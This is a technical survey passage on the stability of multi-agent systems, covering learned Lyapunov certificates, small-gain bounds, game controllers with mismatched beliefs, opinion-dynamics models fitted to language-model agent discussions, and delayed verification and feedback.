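If a system's equations are known or simulated but too complicated for someone to find a Lyapunov function by hand, a neural network can learn one. The network takes a state x and outputs a number V(x). Training penalizes the network wherever V is not positive away from the equilibrium or does not decrease from one step to the next. Often a second network learns the controller at the same time, so that each can adapt to the other. The learned V is only a candidate Lyapunov function until someone shows that it decreases at every state in a region, including those between the sampled points.

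*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) builds part of the stability proof into the architecture. Close to the target state, the learned controller behaves like a classical linear controller, because the learned correction shrinks faster than the linear part. If the linear controller stabilises the system there, the learned one does too, with exponential convergence. This guarantee comes more from the linear controller than from the learning, and it holds only near the target state. An extreme error could push the system well outside that region.

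A weaker condition requires V to fall only on average. *A Novel Multi-Timescale Stability-Preserving Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Controller Framework for Adaptive Control* (2025) takes this average over the states that the controller visits in the long run. Suppose V falls by 1 in 99.9% of the visited states and rises by 500 in the remaining 0.1%. The average change is about −0.5, so the controller passes. The training procedure also clips actions and allows for restarting runs that diverge, which keeps extreme states out of the data. Such a certificate may be adequate for frequent moderate disturbances but not for rare large ones, because the average can be negative even when V rises sharply in a few states.

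Both methods certify a single controlled system, and extending them to a group by brute force quickly becomes impossible. If each agent's state has four numbers and a checker examines 20 values of each, one agent requires 160,000 points, two require 25.6 billion and three require about 4 × 10¹⁵. The construction by Dashkovskiy and colleagues suggests that each agent could instead learn its own V_i, with its neighbours' V_j as extra inputs, and the gains between agents would then go into Γ. With two neighbours, the check needs 64 million points per agent, however large the group is. The hard part is then finding gains that are true upper limits.

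Authors in multi-robot learning sometimes assume these limits. In *Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several flexible robot arms to work in a confined space, with an entanglement rate of 0.7% and a task success rate of 96.8%. Their stability proof assumes that each learned policy has a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. These rates are evidence that the method works in the tested conditions, but they do not establish the bound.

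### Can anyone bound the gain of a learned policy?

The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary feedforward network is at most the product of the norms of its layers' weight matrices. Each matrix can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most its norm, and common activation functions such as ReLU do not stretch differences at all. With ten layers of norm 1.5, the product is about 58, even if the network never amplifies a difference by more than 2, because no difference has to be stretched by the full norm in every layer. A loop assessed with such a bound will fail the small-gain test almost regardless of how it behaves.

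Designers can train the network to keep its norms low, though this makes it somewhat less flexible. *Neural-ESO* (2026) uses the resulting Lipschitz constant in a proof that treats the control error and the error of a disturbance estimator as two connected systems. The constant determines how strong the connection is. If each system loses energy faster than the connection adds it, the errors end up within a fixed bound.

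Further training can invalidate a stability certificate. Suppose an agent with ten layers has a certified gain of 0.8 and its partner has a certified gain of 0.9. If fine-tuning raises the norm of each of the first agent's layers by 5%, the bound on that agent's gain grows by 63% to about 1.3, and the product of the two bounds rises from 0.72 to 1.17. The loop may still be stable, but a product above 1 no longer guarantees it.

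Some architectures guarantee a chosen limit on the gain for every setting of their weights. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, use networks of this kind, and show that even they do not settle the matter. Replacing one stabilising controller by another can destabilise the loop, although either would be safe if it ran forever. Their remedy is to permit a replacement only when the state is close enough to its target. Let γ(F) be the gain of the system under control, γ(M) the gain of the new controller and ε the permitted distance from the target at the moment of replacement. The requirement is

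γ(F) (γ(M) + 1) ε ≤ r,

where r is the share of a total budget that this update may use. If γ(F) is 2, γ(M) is 4 and r is 1, the controller may change only while the state is within 0.1 of the target. A gentler controller with a gain of 1 may take over at 0.25. In the version for disturbances of finite total energy, the squares of all the shares must have a finite sum, so later updates face ever stricter limits.

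In a simulation, two robots had to pass together through a narrow valley while the controller attempted an update every second time step. Over 50 runs, the average loss, which combined distance from the goal, effort and closeness to collisions, was 35% lower than with a fixed neural controller, and 40% lower when two sudden pushes hit the robots. This shows that useful learning is possible under the condition. But one central program controlled both robots, the underlying system was already stable, and its gain had a known upper limit. Saccani and colleagues leave applying their condition during reinforcement learning to future work.

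Agents that retrain separately need a rule that each can follow without monitoring the others. One possible rule is that in every round, whatever its current policy, agent i's new deviation must be at most a_i times its old one plus b_ij times that of each neighbour j. If the matrix of the caps a_i and b_ij has a spectral radius below one, the weighted maximum V(x) falls every round, no matter which agents have just retrained. The two agents with caps of 0.5 on their own deviations and 0.4 and 0.45 on each other's could therefore change policy any number of times. This works because the same measure of distance applies before and after each update. Limits on long-run gains aren't enough, because a new policy can start with a large temporary reaction. The drawback is that every future policy must respect caps chosen in advance.

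None of these methods can currently be applied to language-model agents. Their inputs are text, so a gain is defined only after someone converts their exchange to numbers, such as stated probabilities. Even then, the gain can be very large. An agent that moves from 0.1 to 0.9 when its neighbour moves from 0.49 to 0.51 has a gain of at least 40. Because probabilities stay between 0 and 1, the agents' values cannot grow without bound, but they can oscillate or jump to a wrong answer.

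Experiments alone can't establish the upper limit on the gain that the small-gain theorem needs, because the largest reaction in a sample is only a lower limit. Dhayalkar's measurements, for instance, show how strongly the models reacted in the tests, but the models may be capable of stronger reactions. If an agent usually passes on 0.8 of an error but multiplies it by 50 in one exchange out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 exchanges will miss the larger reaction about 90% of the time.

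## Agents with conflicting beliefs about one another

Strong monotonicity guarantees that agents converge, but only if they all play the same game. Competing firms and separately built robots often don't, because each plans with its own guess about what the others want, and these guesses can conflict. *Stability Despite Misalignment* (Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson, 2026) examines whether a group is stable when each agent's guess would make the group stable if everyone used it. A small example shows that the group can still be unstable.

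### Two safe plans that fail together

Two agents act on a single number x, which both would like to keep near zero:

x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t)

Each action u lies between −50 and 50. If neither agent acts, x shrinks by a fifth every step. Both agents are model predictive game controllers. At every step, each measures x, computes a Nash equilibrium for the next three steps from the costs it attributes to both agents, and carries out only its own first action. Both agents know the equation and their own costs, but each is wrong about the other's costs.

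Every action is a fixed multiple of x as long as the limits on the actions have no effect. The actions marked with an asterisk follow from the published multipliers by subtraction.

| Model in use | Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Multiplier of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use agent 1's model | 0.212x | −0.300x* | 0.712 |
| Both use agent 2's model | −0.336x* | 0.266x | 0.730 |
| Each uses its own model | 0.212x | 0.266x | 1.278 |

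Agent 1 does better by moving in the opposite direction to agent 2. It believes that agent 2 puts a weight of 1.1 on keeping x small, but the true weight is 0.05. It therefore expects agent 2 to pull x back and pushes x away itself. Agent 2 makes the same kind of mistake about agent 1, so each expects the other to correct x and neither does.

Starting from 1, x exceeds 11 after ten steps, even though both agents forecast at each step that it will fall by more than a quarter. Measuring x again doesn't help, because the agents update x but not their beliefs about each other. Agent 1 could easily detect the mistake. It knows the equation and its own action, so it can calculate agent 2's action by subtraction. After one step without noise, it would find +0.266x where it expected −0.300x. A simple safeguard would therefore be to compare each forecast with the outcome and raise an alarm when they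 keep differing in the same direction.

The growth stops only because the agents' actions are limited. Once agent 1 expects agent 2 to pull back with the full 50, it has no reason to push harder as x grows. The state x settles near 309 or −309, depending on which side of zero it started, and doubling the limits would double these values. Keeping x at 309 takes a joint push of about 62 per step, even though both agents want x near zero.

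### One certificate for all the models

Yıldırım and colleagues also give a condition that rules out such failures. It covers any number of agents and state variables, with x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σ_j B_j u_j(t), and requires numbers and a matrix P that satisfy

M(P) + Σ_j λ_j W_j ⪯ −ε I.

The sign ⪯ means that the left side minus the right side has no positive eigenvalue. The condition is a linear matrix inequality because the unknowns P, λ_j and ε appear linearly, so standard software can search for them. The terms have the following meanings.

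- P is a positive definite matrix that defines a distance from the equilibrium x̄, namely V(x) = (x − x̄)ᵀ P (x − x̄).
- M(P) combines P with A and the B_j. Applied to the deviations of the state and of the agents' plans from equilibrium, it gives the exact change in V over one step.
- W_j describes how agent j's plan can respond to the state. If Δx is the deviation of the state and Δu_j that of agent j's whole plan, every plan satisfies −Δu_jᵀ F_j Δx − μ_j |Δu_j|² ≥ 0. Here F_j is the strength with which the state enters agent j's game, and μ_j is the strong monotonicity constant of that game. A plan can therefore deviate by at most ‖F_j‖/μ_j times as much as the state.
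- λ_j is a positive weight for agent j, and ε is a positive safety margin.

For any plan that agent j can produce, the W_j term is zero or positive, so adding it to the change in V gives an upper bound on that change. If this bound is negative, V must fall, and the state returns to equilibrium from any starting point.

Certifying each agent's model separately does not certify the real loop, which takes one action from each row of the table. The certificate for agent 1's model covers the first row, and the one for agent 2's model covers the second. The first certificate depends on agent 2 choosing −0.300x, which it never does. With several state variables, each certificate may also use a different P, and a state can move closer to equilibrium by one measure of distance while moving away by another. The joint inequality avoids both problems because it contains the controllers that the agents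 really use and a single P.

The matrix has 13 rows in the example and 301 for ten such agents, which is manageable. Obtaining the inputs is harder, because checking the condition requires F_j and μ_j for every agent's private model, and competitors have good reasons to keep those models secret.

### How wrong two firms can be about each other

The same paper simulates two firms that supply one market. The state x is the deviation of the price from its normal level, u_i is the amount by which firm i cuts its supply, and

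x(t+1) = 0.65 x(t) + u₁(t) + u₂(t).

Firm 1 gains by moving against its rival, while firm 2 adjusts slowly and tends to follow. But firm 1 believes that firm 2 defends the price and can adjust cheaply, and firm 2 believes that firm 1 is a follower. The parameter δ sets how mistaken these beliefs are, from 0 (correct) to 1 (fully mistaken).

If both firms used the same model, either firm 1's or firm 2's, the price would be stable at every δ. When each firm uses its own, the certificate guarantees stability up to a δ of about 0.48. Small price deviations still die out up to about 0.84 and grow beyond that. At 0.9, the price settles 88.6 units above or below normal, while both firms keep forecasting that it will return to normal. Even at 0.48 the mistake is large, since firm 1 believes that firm 2 puts three times as much weight on the price as it really does.

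Yıldırım and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.48 and 0.84 to their condition being conservative. The W_j terms limit how far each plan can move but allow for worse responses than the actual controllers produce. A small-gain test rejects some stable loops for a similar reason. The two thresholds also cover deviations of different sizes. The value of 0.84 comes from the spectral radius at the equilibrium and applies only to small deviations, whereas below 0.48 the price returns from any distance. A δ of 0.7 is therefore not known to be safe for a market that might suffer a rare, very large error, unless someone also checks large deviations.

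The theorem requires linear dynamics that every agent knows exactly, so the agents may disagree only about costs. It also assumes that they all measure the same current state, which excludes delays and agents that send contradictory messages. The system must also be stable when no agent acts. Together with the bounds on the actions, this limits the damage. In the first example, x cannot stay above 100/0.2 = 500. A system that diverges when left alone has no such limit, and the theorem does not cover it. Agents with conflicting beliefs about the dynamics are likely to be common in practice, but Yıldırım and colleagues leave them to future work.

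A different approach is to correct the agents' actions before they take effect. *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (Tatarenko and Bemporad, 2026) proposes a filter that changes the equilibrium actions as little as possible while making a Lyapunov function fall by a set amount. The proof assumes a shared game, but the idea might carry over to conflicting models because the filter checks the agents' joint action rather than their beliefs. Some central component would then have to see every action in advance. *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty* (2026) guarantees that the state ends up near an equilibrium despite continuing disturbances, but it also assumes a shared game and a known maximum for the disturbances.

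### Disagreement about facts

A wrong belief about another agent is dangerous because it changes how an agent reacts to the state, and so changes the multiplier. A wrong belief about a fact, like a wrong shelf count in the warehouse, often just adds a constant pull. The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen introduced in the 1990s for human groups, describes this case:

x(t+1) = S W x(t) + (I − S) u

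The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) distinguishes the opinions x, which agents express and revise, from their innate opinions u, which stay private and fixed. The matrix W contains the averaging weights, and the diagonal matrix S contains each agent's susceptibility s_i, between 0 and 1. An agent with s_i = 1 only averages opinions, as in the DeGroot model, while an agent with s_i = 0 keeps expressing its innate opinion. Many applications set u equal to the initial expressed opinions.

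If the anchors u reach every agent, directly or through others, the opinions converge to

x* = (I − S W)⁻¹ (I − S) u.

Each final opinion is a weighted average of the private beliefs. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* points out that this outcome is also a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that each agent pays a cost for differing from its neighbours and another for leaving its private belief:

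s_i Σ_j W_ij (x_j − x_i)² + (1 − s_i)(x_i − u_i)².

The point x* is a compromise in which the agents still disagree, but no agent can lower its cost by moving alone.

The tutorial illustrates the model with four agents whose private beliefs are −1, −0.2, 0.6 and 1. Agent 3 never listens to anyone. If the others give no weight to their private beliefs, all four agents end at 0.6. If agents 1, 2 and 4 instead give their private beliefs weights of 0.22, 0.215 and 0.286, with the same influence matrix W, the formula yields final opinions of 0.17, 0.35, 0.6 and 0.67.

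The second group never agrees, but it is the more stable of the two. The spectral radius of S W is about 0.45, so in the long run a temporary error shrinks by more than half each round. If an error raises agent 4's expressed opinion by 9 units, less than 0.01 of it remains after ten rounds. A group is stable if it returns to its equilibrium after such an error, even if the opinions in that equilibrium differ.

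By contrast, an error in a private belief can change final opinions permanently. If agent 4's private belief rises by 9 units, its final opinion rises by about 3.5 and those of agents 1 and 2 by about 1.1 each. An AI agent's private belief might be stored in a system prompt or long-term memory. Stability calculations usually treat the private beliefs, u, as fixed, so they don't cover errors in them. The tutorial notes that the same group can be asymptotically stable if u counts as a constant, but not if u counts as part of the state.

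Disagreement can also last without any anchors. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) notes that averaging can cycle forever on a periodic graph. For example, if two agents start at 0 and 1 and each adopts the other's opinion every round, they keep exchanging values.

### What anchors a language model?

Researchers have fitted these equations to discussions among language-model agents, with results that seem to conflict. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned each agent a stance, then had groups of five discuss for 20 rounds what kind of person "Noah" is. Noah was fictional so that knowledge from training would matter little. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 to 0.98 depending on the model, so starting opinions had a weight of 2% to 18%. The Friedkin–Johnsen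 model described most of the groups fairly well, but not those of Mistral Large. Without reminders of their starting opinions, groups of DeepSeek V3 agents followed plain averaging almost exactly.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, used topics on which models do have leanings: climate change, vaccines and gun control. They fitted eight equations to groups of 30 agents running on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3. The most important addition to averaging was a pull towards one opinion b that all agents in the group share:

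x_i(t+1) = λ_self x_i(t) + λ_neigh × (average of neighbours) + λ₀ x_i(0) + λ_b b

The four weights add up to 1. Including b reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88% on discussions not used for fitting. The weight λ₀ on an agent's own starting opinion never exceeded 0.04. Giving more weight to like-minded neighbours barely improved the predictions.

The shared pull can be strong, as it was for Llama 3.1 on gun control. There, b was 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, and its weight was 0.29, while the neighbours' weight was only 0.004. According to the fitted equation, a group that starts unanimously at −1 ends at about 0.63, and one that starts at 1 ends at about 0.87. The spectral radius is 0.67, so the loop is very stable. The opinion it settles on depends mostly on the model and the topic, and hardly at all on what the agents tell one another.

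The term b may partly reflect the prompts or the method of scoring opinions, as Probine and colleagues acknowledge, and each test set contained only eight runs. Adding b also barely improved predictions of the spread of opinions, so the fits are more informative about where a group's average opinion goes than about how much disagreement remains.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, let each agent have its own anchor b_i and estimated it from the discussion. In their experiment three agents sat in a ring, each hearing one other, and revised the probabilities of possible diseases over five rounds. Their equation is

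x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β_i (b_i − x_i(t)),

where j is the agent that i hears. Setting β_i to zero gives the DeGroot model, and setting b_i to the starting opinion gives the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Both of these keep every probability within the range of the starting opinions. An anchor outside that range can pull opinions out of it. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's first answer.

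The best test is whether anchors estimated from some discussions predict another discussion of the same case. The table gives the average R² for such predictions. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative R² means they are worse than always predicting the average change.

| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchors | Runs leaving the starting range by more than 0.10 |
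|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 77% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 23% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 | 27% |

Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that only the Llama results clearly support hidden anchors. For gpt-oss, the same equation had an R² of 0.61 on the discussions used to fit it, so a good fit to known discussions proves little. This also weakens the evidence from He and colleagues, who measured fit on the same discussions they used for their estimates. An anchor is not a sign of knowledge either, since the Llama groups reached the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

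These studies probably conflict less than they appear to. A model is unlikely to lean either way about a fictional person, so averaging and the assigned stance explain most of the results. Its own leaning emerges on topics like vaccines and gun control. Abedini and colleagues report that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits language-model groups closely, but they allow the private belief to include a bias from training, so their anchor may overlap with the shared opinion b of Probine and colleagues.

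Designers can also impose anchors. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a component to each agent that stores the agent's belief as a number and updates it exactly by the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. The agents still communicate in text, which distorts the numbers. The GPT models exaggerated opinions in both directions, while Llama shifted all of them downwards. These distortions moved the group far from the predicted outcome when agents were easily swayed, but only slightly when they had firm anchors. Some stubbornness can therefore protect a group from errors in its messages, though it makes agreement harder.

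### When disagreement settles, lasts or grows

Two agents are enough to see what decides the outcome. In every round, let each move a fraction a of the way towards the other's opinion and a fraction β towards its own anchor. The gap between their opinions then follows

gap(t+1) = (1 − 2a − β) gap(t) + β × (gap between the anchors).

If the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, the disagreement disappears when the anchors coincide. When they differ, it settles at β/(2a + β) times the distance between the anchors, which is a little under half that distance for a = 0.2 and β = 0.34.

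Copies of one model are likely to have similar anchors, which may be why they usually end up agreeing. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the groups that disagreed at first were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when the agents reflected on their answers without debating. Instructions also affected agreement in the experiments by Yazici and colleagues. The final standard deviation of opinions on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.083 when prompts specified how much weight agents should give their own view and 0.165 when they did not.

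Agents with fixed and different beliefs can keep a large group from agreeing. In Dhayalkar's simulations of Qwen2.5-3B agents, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% when 10% of the agents always returned to a belief of 0.95. Across all eight models, such agents moved the average belief by at most 0.15. The other agents' own leanings seem to have limited this shift. In a group whose members have no such leanings, a single stubborn agent can bring everyone to its own belief.

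Disagreement is unstable only if the gap keeps growing. This can happen if a is negative, meaning that agents move away from opinions they hear. With a = −0.1 and no anchors, the gap grows by 20% per round until the opinions reach the ends of their scale. Anchors with β = 0.34 would stop this growth, but the gap would settle at 2.4 times the gap between the anchors. With a = −0.2, the gap grows by 6% per round even with these anchors.

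Dhayalkar found that 5% to 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's opinion. In real groups of twelve, the gap between the most extreme opinions widened in 6% to 26% of rounds. Dhayalkar calls updates away from the other agent's opinion active repulsion, but an anchor can produce the same movement. Suppose an agent at 0.5 hears 0.8 and has its anchor at 0.1. If the pull toward the other agent is a = 0.2 and the pull toward the anchor is β = 0.34, the agent moves down to about 0.42, even though the other agent pulls it up. A tester who wants to know whether a disagreement could keep growing therefore has to estimate both pulls together, for example by also recording how the agent's opinion changes when it hears from no other agent.

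## Late information and late correction

So far the agents have reacted to the current state, even when they misunderstood one another. But checking takes time, and the error may have changed before the correction arrives. Suppose a checker subtracts 70% of the error in an agent's stock estimate every round. If the checker always sees the current estimate, an error of 10 parts shrinks to 3, then 0.9, then about 0.3. If the checker sees the estimate from two rounds earlier, the errors are

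10, 10, 10, 3, −4, −11, −13.1, −10.3, −2.6, 6.6, 13.8, 15.6, …

The checker sees the original error of 10 three times and subtracts 7 each time, for a total of 21. It also reacts too late to the overshoot, and the swings grow by about 4% per round.

### Itkin's model of a late verifier

Itkin's model (2026) puts such a checker into a network. Agents average their beliefs with their neighbours', while a verifier corrects errors that are d rounds old:

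e(t+1) = e(t) − ηL e(t) − ηκ e(t−d) + ηg

Here e lists the agents' errors, η is the step size, κ is the strength of verification and g is a constant push away from the truth. The matrix L is the graph's Laplacian, which adds up the differences between each agent's error and its neighbours' errors. If some agents always hold the correct answer, their errors are zero, so their rows and columns are removed from L.

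If all links work equally in both directions, the network splits into separate equations. Averaging only rescales each eigenvector of L, and the verifier treats all agents alike, so neither mixes one pattern of errors with another. The size x of a pattern with eigenvalue μ follows

x(t+1) = a x(t) − β x(t−d), with a = 1 − ημ and β = ηκ.

The equation omits the push g because g only moves the equilibrium. The slowest pattern has the smallest μ. If no agent is always right, this pattern is an error that all agents share. Averaging leaves a shared error unchanged, so a is 1 and the equation is the same as the checker's.

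At the limit of stability, the error oscillates without growing or shrinking. To find the limit, set x(t) = z^t, where z = e^{iθ} is a complex number of length one. For a = 1 this gives

z − 1 = −β z^(−d).

The two sides must have the same length, so β = 2 sin(θ/2). They must also have the same angle, so (π + θ)/2 = π − dθ, which gives θ = π/(2d + 1). The correction strength β must therefore stay below

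2 sin(π/(4d + 2)).

| Delay d in rounds | Limit on β | Length of one oscillation at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 rounds |
| 20 | 0.08 | 82 rounds |

A strength of 0.7 is thus stable at a delay of one round but unstable at a delay of two. For long delays, doubling the delay roughly halves the limit on strength.

Staying below the limit doesn't prevent overshoot, which matters when errors can be extreme. With a delay of two rounds and a strength of 0.5, the loop is stable, but a single error of 1,000 swings to −750 before it dies out. Avoiding oscillation altogether at this delay requires a strength of at most 4/27, or about 0.15.

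Averaging raises the limit on β for every pattern except the shared error, as long as ημ is at most 1 for every pattern. At a delay of two rounds, the limit solves β² + aβ = 1. For three agents in a line with η = 0.2, it is 0.62 for a shared error, 0.68 for opposite errors at the two ends and 0.82 for a middle agent that differs from both ends. The limit for the whole network is therefore 0.62. If one end agent always knows the truth, the network's limit rises to 0.64.

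The delay also limits how well the verifier can counter a constant push. If something adds one unit to everyone's error each round, the shared error settles at 1/β whatever the delay, so a stronger verifier leaves less error. But at a delay of five rounds, β must stay below 0.28 to keep the loop from oscillating, so the remaining error is always more than 3.5 units.

The split into patterns fails if the verifier corrects some agents more strongly than others, unless those differences fit the network's patterns. One-way links can also produce complex eigenvalues, and these limits don't directly apply to them.

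### When messages between agents are late too

If messages between agents take c rounds, each pattern follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − ημ x(t−c) − β x(t−d).

When both delays equal d, the two corrections add up, and ημ + β must stay below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The pattern with the largest μ now sets the limit, because late averaging overshoots most on the differences it corrects most strongly.

Late averaging can destabilise even the model without a verifier. For three agents in a line, the largest μ is 3, so at a delay of two rounds η must be below about 0.21. At η = 0.25, a difference between the middle agent and the outer ones grows, although without delay it would shrink to a quarter of its size each round. The average of the three estimates stays constant, so someone monitoring only the average would not notice the growing difference.

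Unequal delays can be worse than equal ones, even when the total delay is the same. Itkin gives an example with ημ = 0.1 and β = 0.784. If messages and verification are each delayed by one round, errors shrink by about 6% per round. If messages arrive immediately but verification takes two rounds, errors grow by about 6% per round.

### Keeping one's own value current

Delayed averaging is unstable in Itkin's model because an agent compares its neighbours' old values with its own equally old value, then applies the difference to its current one. Many other models let each agent use its own current value:

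x_i(t+1) = w_ii x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij x_j(t−d)

If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the new value lies within the range of values from the last d + 1 rounds, so errors can't grow, however long the delay. Yao and Li (2025), in *Convergence of time-delayed opinion dynamics with complex interaction types*, prove that this rule converges at any fixed delay if every closed group contains at least one agent with a positive weight on its own current value. A closed group is a set of agents that all influence one another, directly or indirectly, and that no outside agent influences. The result also covers negative weights, which represent distrust between agents, if the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. In a continuous-time version that also delays each agent's own value, Yao and Li's example converged at a delay of 0.2 time units and diverged at a delay of 1.

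Delays may also vary from message to message. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) proves that agents reach agreement if these delays have an upper bound, and shows that the bound is necessary.

A large step can still destabilise agents that keep their own value current. In *Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Uniform and Nonuniform Communication Delays* (Naderi, Blondin and Roy, 2026), each agent adds c, the step size, times the difference between each neighbour's old value and its own current one. An agent with three neighbours gives its own value a weight of 1 − 3c. As long as c is below one divided by the largest number of neighbours, all weights are positive and any fixed delay is safe. In a simulation of four fully connected agents with delays of one to seven rounds, where this safe limit is 0.33, the agents still converged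 at c = 0.55 but diverged at 0.59. They agreed fastest at 0.25, so exceeding the safe limit did not speed up agreement. For equally connected agents with a delay of at least one round, the paper's own explicit limit is never looser than the safe one, although Naderi and colleagues present it as looser.

Even when a delay doesn't prevent agreement, it changes the value the agents agree on. According to the formula that Naderi and colleagues derive, agents that receive their messages later, or from more neighbours, have more influence on the result. For example, three agents in a line start at 90, 100 and 140, with c = 0.25. Without delay they agree on the average, 110. With a delay of ten rounds they agree on about 108, because the middle agent, with two neighbours, has more influence. In *The Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Consensus Algorithms*, Tsianos and Rabbat (2012) find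 the same kind of shift and recommend the Push-Sum algorithm, which still reaches the true average. In Push-Sum, each agent passes on shares of a sum and of a weight, and divides the sum by the weight to estimate the average.

A similar change would help the late stock checker. The checker could report the correct count instead of the old estimate's error, and the agent could move its current estimate 70% of the way to that count. If the count hasn't changed, an error of 10 shrinks to 3 after the first report and 0.9 after the second, however late they arrive. If workers keep removing parts, the agent's estimate will lag behind the true count but won't oscillate.

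### Do language-model agents oscillate?

An early abstract of Itkin's paper, still in circulation, states that experiments with five open models confirmed the predicted oscillations and that factual questions eliminate them. The version revised in September 2026 makes much weaker claims.

The best agreement with the theory comes from a simulation without language models. Ten simulated agents, two of them always correct, received late corrections whose size levelled off for large errors. At delays of one, two and three rounds, oscillations began at 98% to 102% of the predicted limit.

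In the main experiment with language models, three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A program calculated a suggestion for each agent by subtracting half of an earlier error from the agent's current estimate. Agents were prompted to follow the suggestion and their peers, and not to use outside knowledge. According to the theory, the system should be stable if the program uses the current error, and unstable if the error is five rounds old.

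In an exploratory analysis of all runs, the error varied clearly more over time at the longer lag for five of the six models. For Qwen3.6-35B, its standard deviation rose from 0.055 to 0.265. The result for the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, could be due to chance. For the other five, 96% to 100% of the long-lag runs crossed from one side of the truth to the other, compared with at most 4% of the short-lag runs. This is good evidence that language models pass on a badly timed correction. But the program imposed the rule that makes the loop unstable, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary verification follows such a rule. Each run also recorded only 22 states, too few to show whether the oscillations last.

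A second study used 400 factual questions from the PsiloQA and TruthfulQA collections. Three agents discussed each question with four peers that always repeated wrong answers, while a verifier commented on either current answers or answers five rounds old. Itkin tested whether the share of wrong answers fluctuated more with the late verifier. The result was inconclusive, mainly because agents often declined to answer, which is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one fills in the missing values, the average change in fluctuation lies anywhere between −0.21 and +0.21 for PsiloQA and between −0.14 and +0.13 for TruthfulQA.

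On PsiloQA, 61.2% of answers were correct when the verifier was late and 59.8% when it was prompt. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 79.1% and 78.1%. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The delay therefore seems unlikely to cause a large loss of accuracy in this setting, although a language model that had already seen overall results did part of the scoring. A late comment may do little harm here because the right answer to a factual question doesn't change while the agents talk.

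An overly forceful verifier prompt may be a bigger problem than delay. In an older set of runs on 20 difficult PsiloQA questions, agents ended close to the correct answer on 16 with a strong prompt and on only 8 with a more forceful one. These counts were the same at both delays.

The revision also corrects or withdraws several earlier claims:

- The program had labelled the delays wrongly. In the numerical experiment, the label 1 meant no delay and 6 meant five rounds. One older factual study had compared the labels 0 and 1, which both meant no delay.
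- Itkin had written that only the combination of weak correction and short delay was stable. But a strength of 1.5 without delay is stable too, since it multiplies the error by −0.5 each round.
- Itkin withdrew the interpretation of precision and recall figures for a method that estimated stability from recorded discussions. It had used the wrong delays and had counted constant large errors as instability.
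- The early abstract explained the absence of oscillations on factual questions by saying that an error can't fall below zero, so agents that reach the truth stay there. The revision shows that this argument fails if something keeps pushing agents towards the false answer. In one example the error never becomes negative but repeats 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 forever.

### Learning in games with late feedback

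Agents that learn from payoffs face the same problem when they see the results of their actions late. In the bilinear game, in which simple gradient learners fail to reach the equilibrium, a standard remedy is optimistic learning. Each agent uses the latest change in its payoff gradient v to forecast the next one. If feedback arrives m rounds late and the forecast has weight n, the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) + η v(t−m) + nη (v(t−m) − v(t−m−1)).

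*Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2025) shows that a one-round delay makes the usual version, with n = 1, diverge in matching pennies if the players' choices have no limits. The distance from equilibrium grows if m − n + ½ is positive and shrinks if it is negative. In the bilinear game with a small learning rate η, the distance grows at a rate of approximately (m − n + ½)η² per round. At η = 0.1 and n = 1, it halves about every 139 rounds without delay and doubles in the same time with a one-round delay. Raising n to 2 under that delay makes the distance halve every 139 rounds or so, as it did without delay.

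The forecast's weight n must therefore exceed the delay m. For games with a fixed set of actions, Fujimoto and colleagues prove good performance when n = m + 1 and the learning rate is 1/((m + 1)(m + 2)L), where L bounds how much payoffs change with the players' strategies. At a delay of ten rounds, this rate is 1/66 of the rate without delay.

Forecasting further ahead allows larger learning rates. *Linear Convergence in Games with Delayed Feedback via Extra Prediction* (Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu, 2026) compares forecast weights of m + 1 and 1.5m + 1, where m is the delay in rounds, in bilinear games without limits on actions. For the simplest such game and a delay of ten rounds, the proofs allow a learning rate of about 1/6,800 with the smaller weight and 1/1,400 with the larger one. The guaranteed convergence time grows like m⁵ with the smaller weight but only like m² log m with the larger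 one. These limits on the learning rate are probably much stricter than necessary, since the 2025 experiments on matching pennies worked at a rate of 0.01 with the same delay.

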